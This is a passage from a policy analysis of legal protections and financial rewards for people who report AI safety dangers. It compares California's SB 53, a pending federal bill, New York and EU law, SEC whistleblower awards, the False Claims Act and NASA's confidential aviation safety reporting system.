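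This will often be safer for covered employees too, because an official can check a statement against a test log but has no such record for an estimate of how many people a shutdown would kill. However, if the company's safety framework is vague or promises little, staff will struggle to show that anyone has departed from it.

Both kinds of protection cover only employees whose contracts fall under California law. Independent contractors are not covered, although the Institute for Law & AI thinks some who work full-time for one company for a long period could persuade a court to treat them as employees.

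### Where the report may go

A covered employee may report a danger to the state attorney general, a "federal authority", a manager above her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The California Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, though an employee could easily think it is, because the Office collects incident reports from the companies and must also accept them from the public. If the engineer sent the Office her test result without alleging a breach of the law, SB 53 might not protect her.

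SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority" either, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The law also doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public, even if the danger is imminent.

A large developer must also share the reports from its anonymous internal channel, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. That makes it harder for a middle manager to hide a complaint from them. But the launch is three weeks away, so the engineer's first monthly update could arrive after it, and the directors might not hear of her report for another two months.

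The law requires the channel to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the word. A company could put its own lawyers in charge, and their duty is to the company, not the person reporting. It may also try to work out who sent an anonymous report, which will not be difficult if only a dozen people can use the channel. A person needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a weak hunch and is then identified therefore has no claim for retaliation under the new sections.

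Reporting to the attorney general's office offers limited anonymity. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the Institute for Law & AI found no requirement that the state keep the sender's identity confidential. The attorney general may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. That list doesn't include the employee's identity, though the attorney general must leave it out of the office's annual summary of staff reports. The first summary is due in January 2027 and should give the legislature an official figure for how many staff have used the law.

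A report can be protected even if no one has the authority to act on it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken a law. If the engineer reports a danger but no violation of law, the company can't lawfully punish her for the report, but it may still be free to launch.

### If the company retaliates

Suppose the engineer writes to the attorney general, and a month later the company fires her, citing poor performance. Under SB 53, she must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Shifting the burden of proof to the company makes sense because it has the performance reviews and the managers' messages,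 and she has probably lost access to both.

She can also ask a court for a temporary order, for example to get her job back while the case continues. She only needs to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues. The order stays in force if the company appeals. If she wins the case, the court may make the company pay her lawyers.

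SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A consent requirement like the one alleged in the SEC complaint against OpenAI would be illegal from the day a covered employee signed it, even if the company never enforced it. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body, an exception that could matter for military work.

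The state's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, an amount SB 53 took over from the older law. Even the smallest "large" developer takes in that much roughly every ten minutes. Other breaches of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million each, so the maximum fine for failing to file a report can be a hundred times the maximum for punishing the employee who pointed out the failure. A lawsuit by the employee is a much stronger deterrent, but only if the employee is willing to sue.

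### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers employees and independent contractors, including former ones. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue. An "employer" is almost anyone in business who pays for work, so the Act could protect a nurse who reports a danger from her hospital's diagnostic software.

The bill would protect reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that "substantial and specific" has been the test for federal employees' reports for decades, and that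 courts haven't taken it to require a catastrophe. Whistleblowers need only a reasonable belief that the problem fits one of these definitions, and may report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or a manager.

The words "failure to appropriately respond" are the most disputed part of the bill. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete them. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law has such a requirement, that the whistleblower would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

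They slightly overstate the burden, because the bill protects anyone who *reasonably believes* that the conduct is a violation. The engineer wouldn't have to prove that her manager's response was inadequate, only that a sensible person could think so. The timing is a bigger problem. On the day she first tells her manager about the pumps, the company hasn't yet failed to respond. If he fires her that afternoon, the company's lawyers can argue that she reported a danger but no violation, and the bill would leave her unprotected even though she did what most companies tell their staff to do.

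Deleting the words would be better than keeping them. They have some merit, because developers run these tests to find dangers, and a company that has found and fixed one may not want its staff reporting it to Congress. But an official could see fairly quickly that the company had dealt with the problem, so protecting such a report would do little harm.

The bill also protects reports about breaches of federal law but not of state law, which leaves a gap. If a contractor in San Francisco learned that a developer had lied to California about its tests, California's law wouldn't protect him because he isn't an employee, and the federal bill might not because the lie breached a state statute. For the bill to cover his report, he would have to argue that the lie was also a failure to respond to a danger.

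Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill's burden of proof comes from a law that protects aviation workers and, like SB 53, uses the contributing-factor test. A successful whistleblower would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

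Doubling the lost pay may not fully compensate AI staff, because much of what they earn is equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Suppose half is equity, an engineer loses a year's pay in retaliation for a report, and a court refuses to count the equity. Her lost salary would be about $278,000, and twice that is $557,000, the same as she would have earned without the retaliation. If the shares had risen in the meantime, she would be worse off than if she had not made the report.

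Courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost equity, but the law is unsettled, and Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly. The existing text already forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which could well cover a threat like OpenAI's in 2024 to exclude a former employee from share sales.

No contract could waive these rights or force a whistleblower into arbitration, a private process that keeps disputes out of court. But Sayidali and colleagues argue that this helps only people who have already spoken. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know the agreements can't be enforced. Sayidali and colleagues want a ban on imposing such agreements at all, which the SEC already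 has for financial reports. California's SB 53 has one too, though only for covered employees, so it goes further than the federal bill on this point.

Gitau and colleagues also propose a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. California already has a similar rule. The presumption would help people like Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whom OpenAI dismissed, but only if their reports qualified for protection. Her reported concerns, about sexual content and child safety, don't look like catastrophic risks under SB 53. Under the federal bill, she could argue that they involved a substantial and specific danger to the public. The drawback is that the presumption would also make it harder to punish someone for real misconduct after they had made a safety report.

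Their proposed penalties are much harsher than California's. A company could be fined up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five if the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. The bill exists largely to protect that kind of disclosure, so the five-year maximum would probably apply in most serious cases. A large fine seems justified, but the prison terms might make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a safety concern, even when they had good reason to.

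### The bill's progress in Congress

The Senate sent the bill to its health, education, labour and pensions committee on May 15, 2025. More than a year later, wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), showed no further action. A companion bill exists in the House.

Grassley and Coons's amendment to the defence bill, proposed in June 2026, was a way to bypass the committee. Sayidali and colleagues credit it with extending protection to contractors, though the original bill already covered them. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), the Senate's version of the defence bill left committee on June 16 and the House passed its own on July 22. The two chambers then had to negotiate a common text. In early December, neither the defence bill nor any of the whistleblower language was law yet. If the final text leaves the amendment out, its sponsors will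 have to start again in the new Congress.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, the draft Great American AI Act shares some of the bill's features, including the reasonable-belief test and the ban on forced arbitration, at least to some extent. But it protects only reports of violations of federal AI laws. If Congress replaced SB 53's whistleblower sections with a clause like that, the engineer would lose her right to report a danger that breaks no law.

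### New York, Europe and company policies

New York's general labour law protects employees and contractors in every industry. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. It therefore protects more AI workers, and reports of more kinds of danger, than California's AI-specific law. Its main restriction is that workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to an official, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

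The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, which since August 2026 include breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, volunteers, shareholders and the staff of suppliers. Unlike SB 53, it also protects relatives who might suffer at work for someone else's report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Someone who goes public keeps their protection if the official channels failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The Directive covers only breaches of the law, but a company with one of the largest models is probably committing a breach if it ignores a serious risk, because the AI Act obliges it to assess and reduce such risks.

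The European AI Office opened its online reporting tool before this protection took effect. Koch, who contributed expertise while the Office was designing the tool, describes it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI. The directive presumably doesn't cover the engineer in California. If she reported the danger only to the AI Office, SB 53 might not protect her either, because the Office is neither the state attorney general nor, on any natural reading, a "federal authority".

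A company's own policy can go further than the law, for instance by covering contractors or promising never to take away vested shares. SB 53 requires large developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, campaigns for other companies to publish theirs. Publishing them would let outsiders check who investigates a report and whether staff may go straight to a regulator. But companies can usually rewrite their policies, and an employee who relied on one might be unable to enforce it in court, so policies are most useful for problems that managers are willing to fix.

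### Five hard cases

The table assumes that each person has a reasonable belief and reports to someone on the law's list.

| Case | California (in force) | Federal bill (not law) | New York (in force) | EU directive (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor who tests models | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An evaluator employed by an outside organisation | Not against the developer | Only against their own employer | Probably not | Probably, if the organisation is a supplier |
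| A risk of 40 deaths | Usually not, unless the company also broke the law | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes | Only if it involves a breach of EU law |
| A danger that breaks no law | Only for covered employees, and only if catastrophic | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes | No, though few serious dangers will be lawful |
| An employee whose visa depends on the job | Job protected and a quick court order possible, but no visa clause | Job protected, but no visa clause | Job protected, and threats to call immigration authorities count as retaliation | Job protected and interim relief possible, but no visa clause |

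The outside evaluator is the most worrying case. Developers give specialist organisations early access to their models, often under an unpaid partnership. An evaluator might discover that the developer published only the flattering results, or that it designed the test to make the model look weaker than it was. The developer can't fire her, but it can cut off her organisation's access to the models it exists to test. The federal bill would stop her own employer from dismissing her, but it wouldn't restrain the developer, because the developer doesn't pay her.

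Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That seems about right, because it would cover the evaluator without covering every member of the public who tries to break a chatbot. Enforcement would still be difficult, since a company can always say it ended a partnership to save money.

The limit of 50 in SB 53 is less rigid than it looks. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an accident that killed 40 people and seriously injured 11 would qualify. Forecasts are also rarely exact. If the engineer's best guess is 40 deaths but there is a real chance of 60, she could reasonably argue that she has found a material risk of more than 50. But she would need a lawyer to tell her so, and many people in her position would see that 40 is less than 50 and not report the risk.

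An engineer whose visa depends on her employer's sponsorship may have to leave the United States long before she wins a retaliation case. Double back pay would not make up for uprooting her family or losing years of progress towards permanent residence. California's temporary court orders could help if a judge acted fast enough. Gitau and colleagues propose that the federal government let visa holders who make a credible showing of retaliation stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. To deter weak complaints filed in order to stay, they would require documents that show both the disclosure and what the employer did next.

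### Narrow or wide protection

The main argument for SB 53's narrow approach is that the people responsible for dealing with serious incidents are also the best placed to judge them. If the law protects only their reports, officials will get fewer but better reports, which matters when there are few officials and they lack technical knowledge. A narrow law also gives fewer people a legal reason to pass on confidential information, so it should discourage candour inside the company less.

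These concerns are reasonable, but restricting who may report is a poor way to address them. The requirement of reasonable belief already excludes most uninformed reports. A payroll employee who doesn't understand how a model works would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that it could cause a mass poisoning, but he can recognise a false statement in an email. The risk of a leak depends far more on who receives the information than on who sends it, so a contractor's confidential report to the attorney general is no more likely to reach a competitor than an employee's.

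Narrow definitions also exclude people by accident. After Congress protected whistleblowers at listed companies in 2002, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress later had to amend the law. The term "covered employee" could easily cause a similar problem. When companies reorganise their safety teams or hire contractors to do the testing, perhaps for good reasons, some of the people who know most will lose their protection.

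So the law should probably protect anyone with authorised access to a developer's unreleased models or internal safety information. It should use the "substantial and specific danger" test without requiring a minimum number of deaths, but protect most reports only if they go to officials or managers. The state would need more staff to sort the reports, but they would cost little compared with the harm the law is meant to prevent.

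Deciding when the law should protect someone who goes public is harder. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when earlier reports have brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They would not protect disclosures of classified information. The first two conditions are sensible. The third could cover almost anyone, because employers retaliated in more than half of the well-known cases that Beri and Baker studied, and an employee could cite that figure to justify going straight to a journalist. A stricter version would require employees to try a regulator first, since it can't fire them, unless the danger was imminent.

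## Protection and rewards for informants in finance

Unlike AI staff, financial informants in the United States can report to a regulator that has the people and powers to act on a tip, and they may receive a large reward. Congress, the courts and the SEC built this system over more than 20 years, and they usually fixed a flaw only after someone had lost a case because of it.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and its early failures

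Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts from investors. Employees of Enron and of its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, had tried to report the misconduct, and some lost their jobs for it. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (vLex), outside lawyers had advised Enron that the law did not generally forbid silencing whistleblowers. Congress learned that employees are often the only first-hand witnesses to a complex fraud.

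The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it illegal for listed companies to dismiss, demote, threaten or harass an employee for reporting fraud. The employee must reasonably believe that someone has broken an SEC rule, a federal law against defrauding shareholders, or one of four general fraud statutes. The current text, in the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, protects reports to federal agencies, members of Congress and managers. The agency, which is part of the Department of Labor, investigates complaints of retaliation. An employee who wins gets their job back, lost pay with interest, and legal costs.

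The first dispute was over which disclosures to Congress the law protected. The department said it covered people who spoke to an authorised committee investigation, but not those who went to an individual member. Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, the senators who had written the provision, objected, and the department reversed its position, as PLANSPONSOR's *DoL Revises WhistleBlower Interpretation* reported.

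The dispute over unlisted subsidiaries lasted much longer. According to the two senators, it was behind many of the department's 1,000 or more early dismissals, and they were still protesting in October 2010, in a letter that River Cities' Reader (2010) printed in full. Big companies employ many of their staff through subsidiaries. One employment lawyer said the department's reading would have excluded even the Enron whistleblowers.

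She was speaking to the Center for Public Integrity, whose *Federal bureaucracy dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims* (2010) gives the best figures on how often complainants won. From 2002 to June 2010 the department upheld 25 complaints and dismissed 1,066, a success rate of about 2%. It upheld none in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. Another 230 cases were settled. Counting settlements as wins, as OSHA wanted, would raise the rate to 19%, but lawyers who handled these cases said a settlement might be only a letter of recommendation.

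The department rejected strong complaints as well as clearly weak ones, though employers' lawyers thought the rate was low because most complaints were weak. Amy Stroupe, a fraud investigator at the bank BB&T, had uncovered a huge Ponzi scheme that was using the bank's loans. The bank fired her, and OSHA found no retaliation. On appeal, a judge ruled that the bank had retaliated, calling it "virtually unfathomable" that BB&T would fire such an employee over minor issues. The 2% figure leaves out appeals like hers and is now 16 years old.

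### What Dodd-Frank changed

Few people on Wall Street or in the mortgage industry had reported the conduct that led to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. In July 2010 Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act, which fixed several defects in the whistleblower protections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It extended them to credit rating agencies and to any subsidiary whose finances appear in a listed parent's consolidated accounts. Employees got 180 days instead of 90 to file a complaint, and the right to a jury if they went to court. The act also voided agreements that would have forced their complaints into private arbitration. The original 2002 text, on the Department of Labor's website, has no such ban.

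Even 180 days is short for someone who has just lost a job and has never heard of Sarbanes-Oxley. Dodd-Frank also created a separate claim for retaliation, with at least six years to file in most cases, direct access to a federal court and double back pay. The act also required the SEC to start paying informants.

### Three Supreme Court rulings

Mutual funds usually have no employees, because private companies run them under contract. Two people who worked for such companies in the Fidelity group said they had suffered retaliation for raising concerns about the funds. An appeals court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect them, because the funds were listed but the companies employing them were not. In March 2014 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. It held that the law covers the staff of a listed company's private contractors and subcontractors, according to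 SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*.

The dissenting judges feared that a babysitter could now sue a parent who worked for a listed company. The majority mentioned some possible limits, such as requiring the contract to last for a significant period, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies’ Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014).

Gitau and colleagues call the position of outside AI evaluators "directly analogous" to *Lawson*. The situations are similar, but the ruling protected people from retaliation by their own employer, and evaluators have more to fear from the developer than from their employer.

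The second ruling narrowed the law. The property company Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. He had missed the 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected his claim because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC, and he hadn't. Anyone who wants double back pay therefore has to contact the SEC before the employer retaliates. This gives staff a good reason to bypass their managers, which companies say they don't want. Grassley has sponsored bills to protect people who report internally as well.

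The third case shows how long a claim can take. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for clients of the Swiss bank UBS. He complained to a supervisor that colleagues had broken SEC rules, and UBS fired him. A jury decided in his favour, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not proved that UBS meant to retaliate. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, an employee must prove that the report contributed to the punishment, but need not prove "retaliatory intent".

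A year later the appeals court threw out the verdict again. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The appeals court said the report must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal, according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025). UBS no longer had to pay the $903,300 the jury had awarded or $1.77 million in legal bills. In November 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case again, Swissinfo reported in *Fired UBS Strategist Rejected by Supreme Court on Whistleblowing*.

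The stricter wording would probably have changed few jurors' votes, but Murray, who had sued in 2014, lost his verdict over the difference. The same argument could come up in AI cases, because the AI Whistleblower Protection Act takes its burden of proof from the same aviation law as Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Contracts that keep staff quiet

All of these laws help people who have already spoken up. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, addresses contracts that keep people from doing so. It forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

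The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. Witnesses in KBR's internal investigations had to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without permission from the company's lawyers. The SEC didn't know of anyone the warning had silenced, but the rule didn't require it to find anyone. KBR paid $130,000, a trivial amount for a company with billions in revenue. Some later penalties were much larger. In 2024 JPMorgan's securities arm paid $18 million over agreements it had made some customers sign.

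The rule also applies to unlisted companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over exit agreements in which departing employees gave up their right to a whistleblower award. Lawyers could therefore use securities law against OpenAI's agreements in 2024.

### The reward for a $50 million penalty

The SEC pays people who volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10 to 30% of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

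Suppose an accountant shows the SEC that her bank has inflated its profits, and the bank is ordered to pay a $50 million penalty. If it pays in full, she receives between $5 million and $15 million. If it collapses after paying $20 million, she receives between $2 million and $6 million. If it never pays, she receives nothing, however good her evidence was. One informant was in roughly that position in September 2025. The SEC praised the informant's help but had not collected any money to share.

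The SEC also decides the percentage. It normally awards the full 30% if that is $5 million or less and nothing counts against the informant. The accountant's case is too big for that, since 30% exceeds $5 million once sanctions pass about $17 million. She can increase her share by explaining the bank's transactions to investigators and identifying witnesses. Reporting to the bank first isn't compulsory, but it can also raise her award. Delay or involvement in the fraud can lower it. In the 2025 fiscal year, the SEC cut eight awards because the informants had waited too long, and four because they had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

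The SEC pays awards from a fund made up of penalties from people who break securities law. In the year to September 2026 it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, up from 48 awards worth about $60 million the year before, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The total varies a lot because a few cases account for much of it. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, from Whistleblower Network News, puts it at $600 million in 2023 and $255 million in 2024. A single award made up nearly half of the 2023 total.

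Most informants never receive an award. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. That year it denied claims from 275 people, and only about one in seven of those who got a final answer received an award.

Awards also depend on how aggressive the SEC is, because informants earn less for the same information when it collects less. The SEC (2026) announced that it brought 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the 2026 fiscal year. Two years earlier it had obtained orders for a record $8.2 billion.

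### A danger that breaks no law

The engineer with the water-supply test would earn nothing from this scheme, even if her report prevented a disaster. Building a model that can shut down a city's pumps does not in itself break securities law, so there would be no sanctions from which to pay her a 30% share.

Sarbanes-Oxley wouldn't protect her either. In an early case, an employee said her company had fired her for complaining about a workplace ventilation hazard. A judge dismissed the claim because a ventilation problem is neither fraud nor a threat to investors, the Center for Public Integrity reported.

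If the engineer's company had told investors that its models couldn't attack infrastructure, though, the SEC could treat the statement as misleading, and she might qualify for an award. But the company could correct the statement and launch the model anyway. The SEC's job is to make sure that investors know about the risk, and investors might be willing to accept it.

Paying informants a share of the penalty is also a poor fit for safety, because penalties tend to grow with the harm, so an informant who speaks after a disaster could earn far more than one who prevents it. Reducing awards for late reports is a reasonable answer in finance, where losses often build up over years and an early report can still prevent most of them, but it works less well if the harm comes all at once.

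### Suing on the government's behalf

The SEC can ignore a tip, and the informant can do little about it. Under the False Claims Act, an informant can go to court without waiting for an agency to act. Congress passed the act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union army, and strengthened it in 1986 with amendments that Senator Chuck Grassley co-wrote, according to his office's *Grassley Fights for Whistleblower Protections*.

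The informant sues the company in the government's name and files the case in secret, so that the Department of Justice can investigate and decide whether to take over. If the department declines, the informant can usually continue the case alone. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The informant gets 15 to 25% of the money recovered if the government joins the case and 25 to 30% if it doesn't.

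Suppose a hospital chain overcharged the government by $10 million. The court would triple that to $30 million, and the informant would receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million with the government's help, or $7.5 million to $9 million without it. The higher share compensates for the much greater risk of suing without that help. Informants filed 979 of these suits in the 2024 fiscal year.

Such a law would be attractive for AI because an informant wouldn't need to persuade an understaffed agency to bring the case. The existing act could apply if a developer sold a model to a federal agency and lied about its safety tests to get paid. But the act only covers cheating the government out of money. If the engineer's company sells only to private customers, or describes the test honestly, she has no claim.

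### Evidence on who reports fraud and why

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%), even though finding fraud was part of the job for both. Most cases were exposed by others, such as journalists and industry regulators.

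In the same study, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where companies bill the government and the False Claims Act therefore offers rewards, compared with 14% in other industries. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. But it isn't an experiment, and healthcare fraud may be easier for employees to spot, since a nurse can see that a patient never had the treatment on the bill.

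Of the employees the study could identify by name, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly. That is even higher than the rate of retaliation in Beri and Baker's sample of famous cases.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, tested whether the prospect of losing income keeps workers from reporting problems. American states raise their unemployment benefits at different times, and higher benefits make it less painful to lose a job. When benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with OSHA, even though nobody had offered them a reward. The complaints were about physical dangers, which makes the study more relevant to AI than most research on fraud. But unemployment benefits would replace only a tiny part of an AI engineer's pay, so raising them would do little for AI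 engineers.

For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained more than a million internal reports from a firm that runs hotlines for American listed companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline more went on to have fewer lawsuits. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

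Hotlines may help managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may have both busy hotlines and fewer problems. Either way, a frontier developer that received no internal safety reports in a year would have little reason to present that as a good sign.

### Do rewards attract the wrong people?

One objection to rewards is that they encourage opportunists to send weak or invented tips. The SEC's two most prolific correspondents show that a few people can create a lot of work. The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in the 2025 fiscal year. However, this power is aimed at people who claim awards, and someone can send thousands of useless tips without claiming one.

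Rewards don't seem to have lowered the quality of lawsuits. Dyck and his co-authors found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous cases in healthcare. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used confidential Department of Justice records of False Claims Act suits and found that stronger financial incentives led to more suits. The department joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the money had mainly attracted opportunists, those shares should have fallen. However, a lawsuit needs a lawyer and a lot of time, so this is weaker evidence about schemes that let anybody send in a tip through a website.

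Companies also worry that rewards will tempt staff to bypass internal channels, or even to let a fraud grow before reporting it. In several earlier annual reports, the SEC said that around four in five of the insiders who won awards had first raised the problem at work. Some may have done so because internal reporting can increase an award, but companies want them to report internally whatever the motive. The figure covers only successful claims, so it doesn't show how often other informants go straight to the SEC. *Digital Realty* probably discourages internal reporting more than the rewards do, because it leaves employees who report only to their managers without Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation.

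### What AI law could borrow

An AI law could easily copy these protections, covering contractors and subsidiaries and banning gag agreements from the start. It should also protect people who report only to their managers, as Somers did, as fully as those who report to officials.

Rewards are harder to provide, because they depend on a regulator that can impose large penalties. No American agency regulates AI safety as the SEC regulates securities. The SEC rewards informants only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so under its rule an informant would receive nothing from a single $1 million fine, the most that SB 53 allows for one breach. Without that threshold, the SEC's maximum award of 30% would come to $300,000, or about half a year's pay for the typical Anthropic engineer. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI. Matching that would take almost $7 million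 in penalties at the maximum rate, or $20 million at the minimum rate of 10%.

Owning shares can also discourage employees from reporting. An employee with $3 million in vested shares who reports a serious danger loses $300,000 if the news lowers the company's value by 10%. Laws against retaliation don't cover that loss, because the employer hasn't done anything to her. Colleagues who own shares lose money too, and may resent her.

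Dodd-Frank's double back pay was not designed for this kind of pay. Gitau and colleagues point to a recent California case, *Shah v. Skillz*, which held that stock options are not wages. They suggest that a whistleblower who wins could receive her unvested shares immediately, rather like an SEC award. But shares in an unlisted company may be impossible to sell for years, and their value would depend on the company she had just reported.

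A regulator could instead pay for information about dangers that break no law. It would then have to put a price on a disaster that didn't happen, and the most alarming reports would seem to deserve the most money. Arguing with informants about how many lives they had saved would be a poor use of a small agency's time.

Replacing lost income seems a better place to start. If a company fired an employee after she made a report that officials found worth investigating, a public fund could pay her salary and the value of her expected shares while her case went through the courts. The fund would give her no reason to exaggerate the danger, and she could afford to wait for a verdict. For an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, two years of support would cost about $1.1 million. That is more than the largest fine for a single breach of SB 53, so California would have to raise its fines or use other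 money.

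## Confidential reporting without punishment in aviation

Whistleblower laws mostly help people who report someone else's misconduct, and do little for a mechanic who needs to report that he left a bolt loose. The United States has had a system for people like him since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send accounts of errors and hazards to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the lessons. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can suspend a pilot's licence, agrees not to punish most honest mistakes.

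### The crash of TWA flight 514

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board.

Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Nobody was hiding the problem, so no whistleblower was needed. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

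The FAA set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, according to the pilots' association AOPA in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA knew about aviation but, unlike the FAA, could not fine pilots or suspend their licences. NASA researchers designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

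### From a mistake to a warning

Suppose an airline captain lands at Los Angeles in heavy rain and turns towards a closed piece of pavement because she doesn't see the faded X painted on it. Her first officer stops her, and nothing is damaged. That evening she spends half an hour filling in NASA's online form. The top part, called the identification strip, holds her name and contact details.

NASA records when the report arrived, and two analysts screen it within five working days. According to NASA, the analysts are retired controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots. They first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They refer crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator. Those referrals include the reporter's name, so the reporter's identity is not kept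 confidential in either case. The captain's report describes neither a crime nor an accident, and an analyst might phone her to ask how close she was before she could see the X.

The analysts then delete everything that could identify her or anyone else in the report. They send the strip back to her and keep no copy, so she has the only proof that she filed. If they choose it for full analysis, a version without names goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

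When a hazard is urgent, the analysts can send an alert, again without names, to whoever can fix it, without waiting for the report to enter the database. The captain is invented, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a real alert from 2023 about markings at Los Angeles airport. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards but that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather, and said the airport would repaint and enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway edge.

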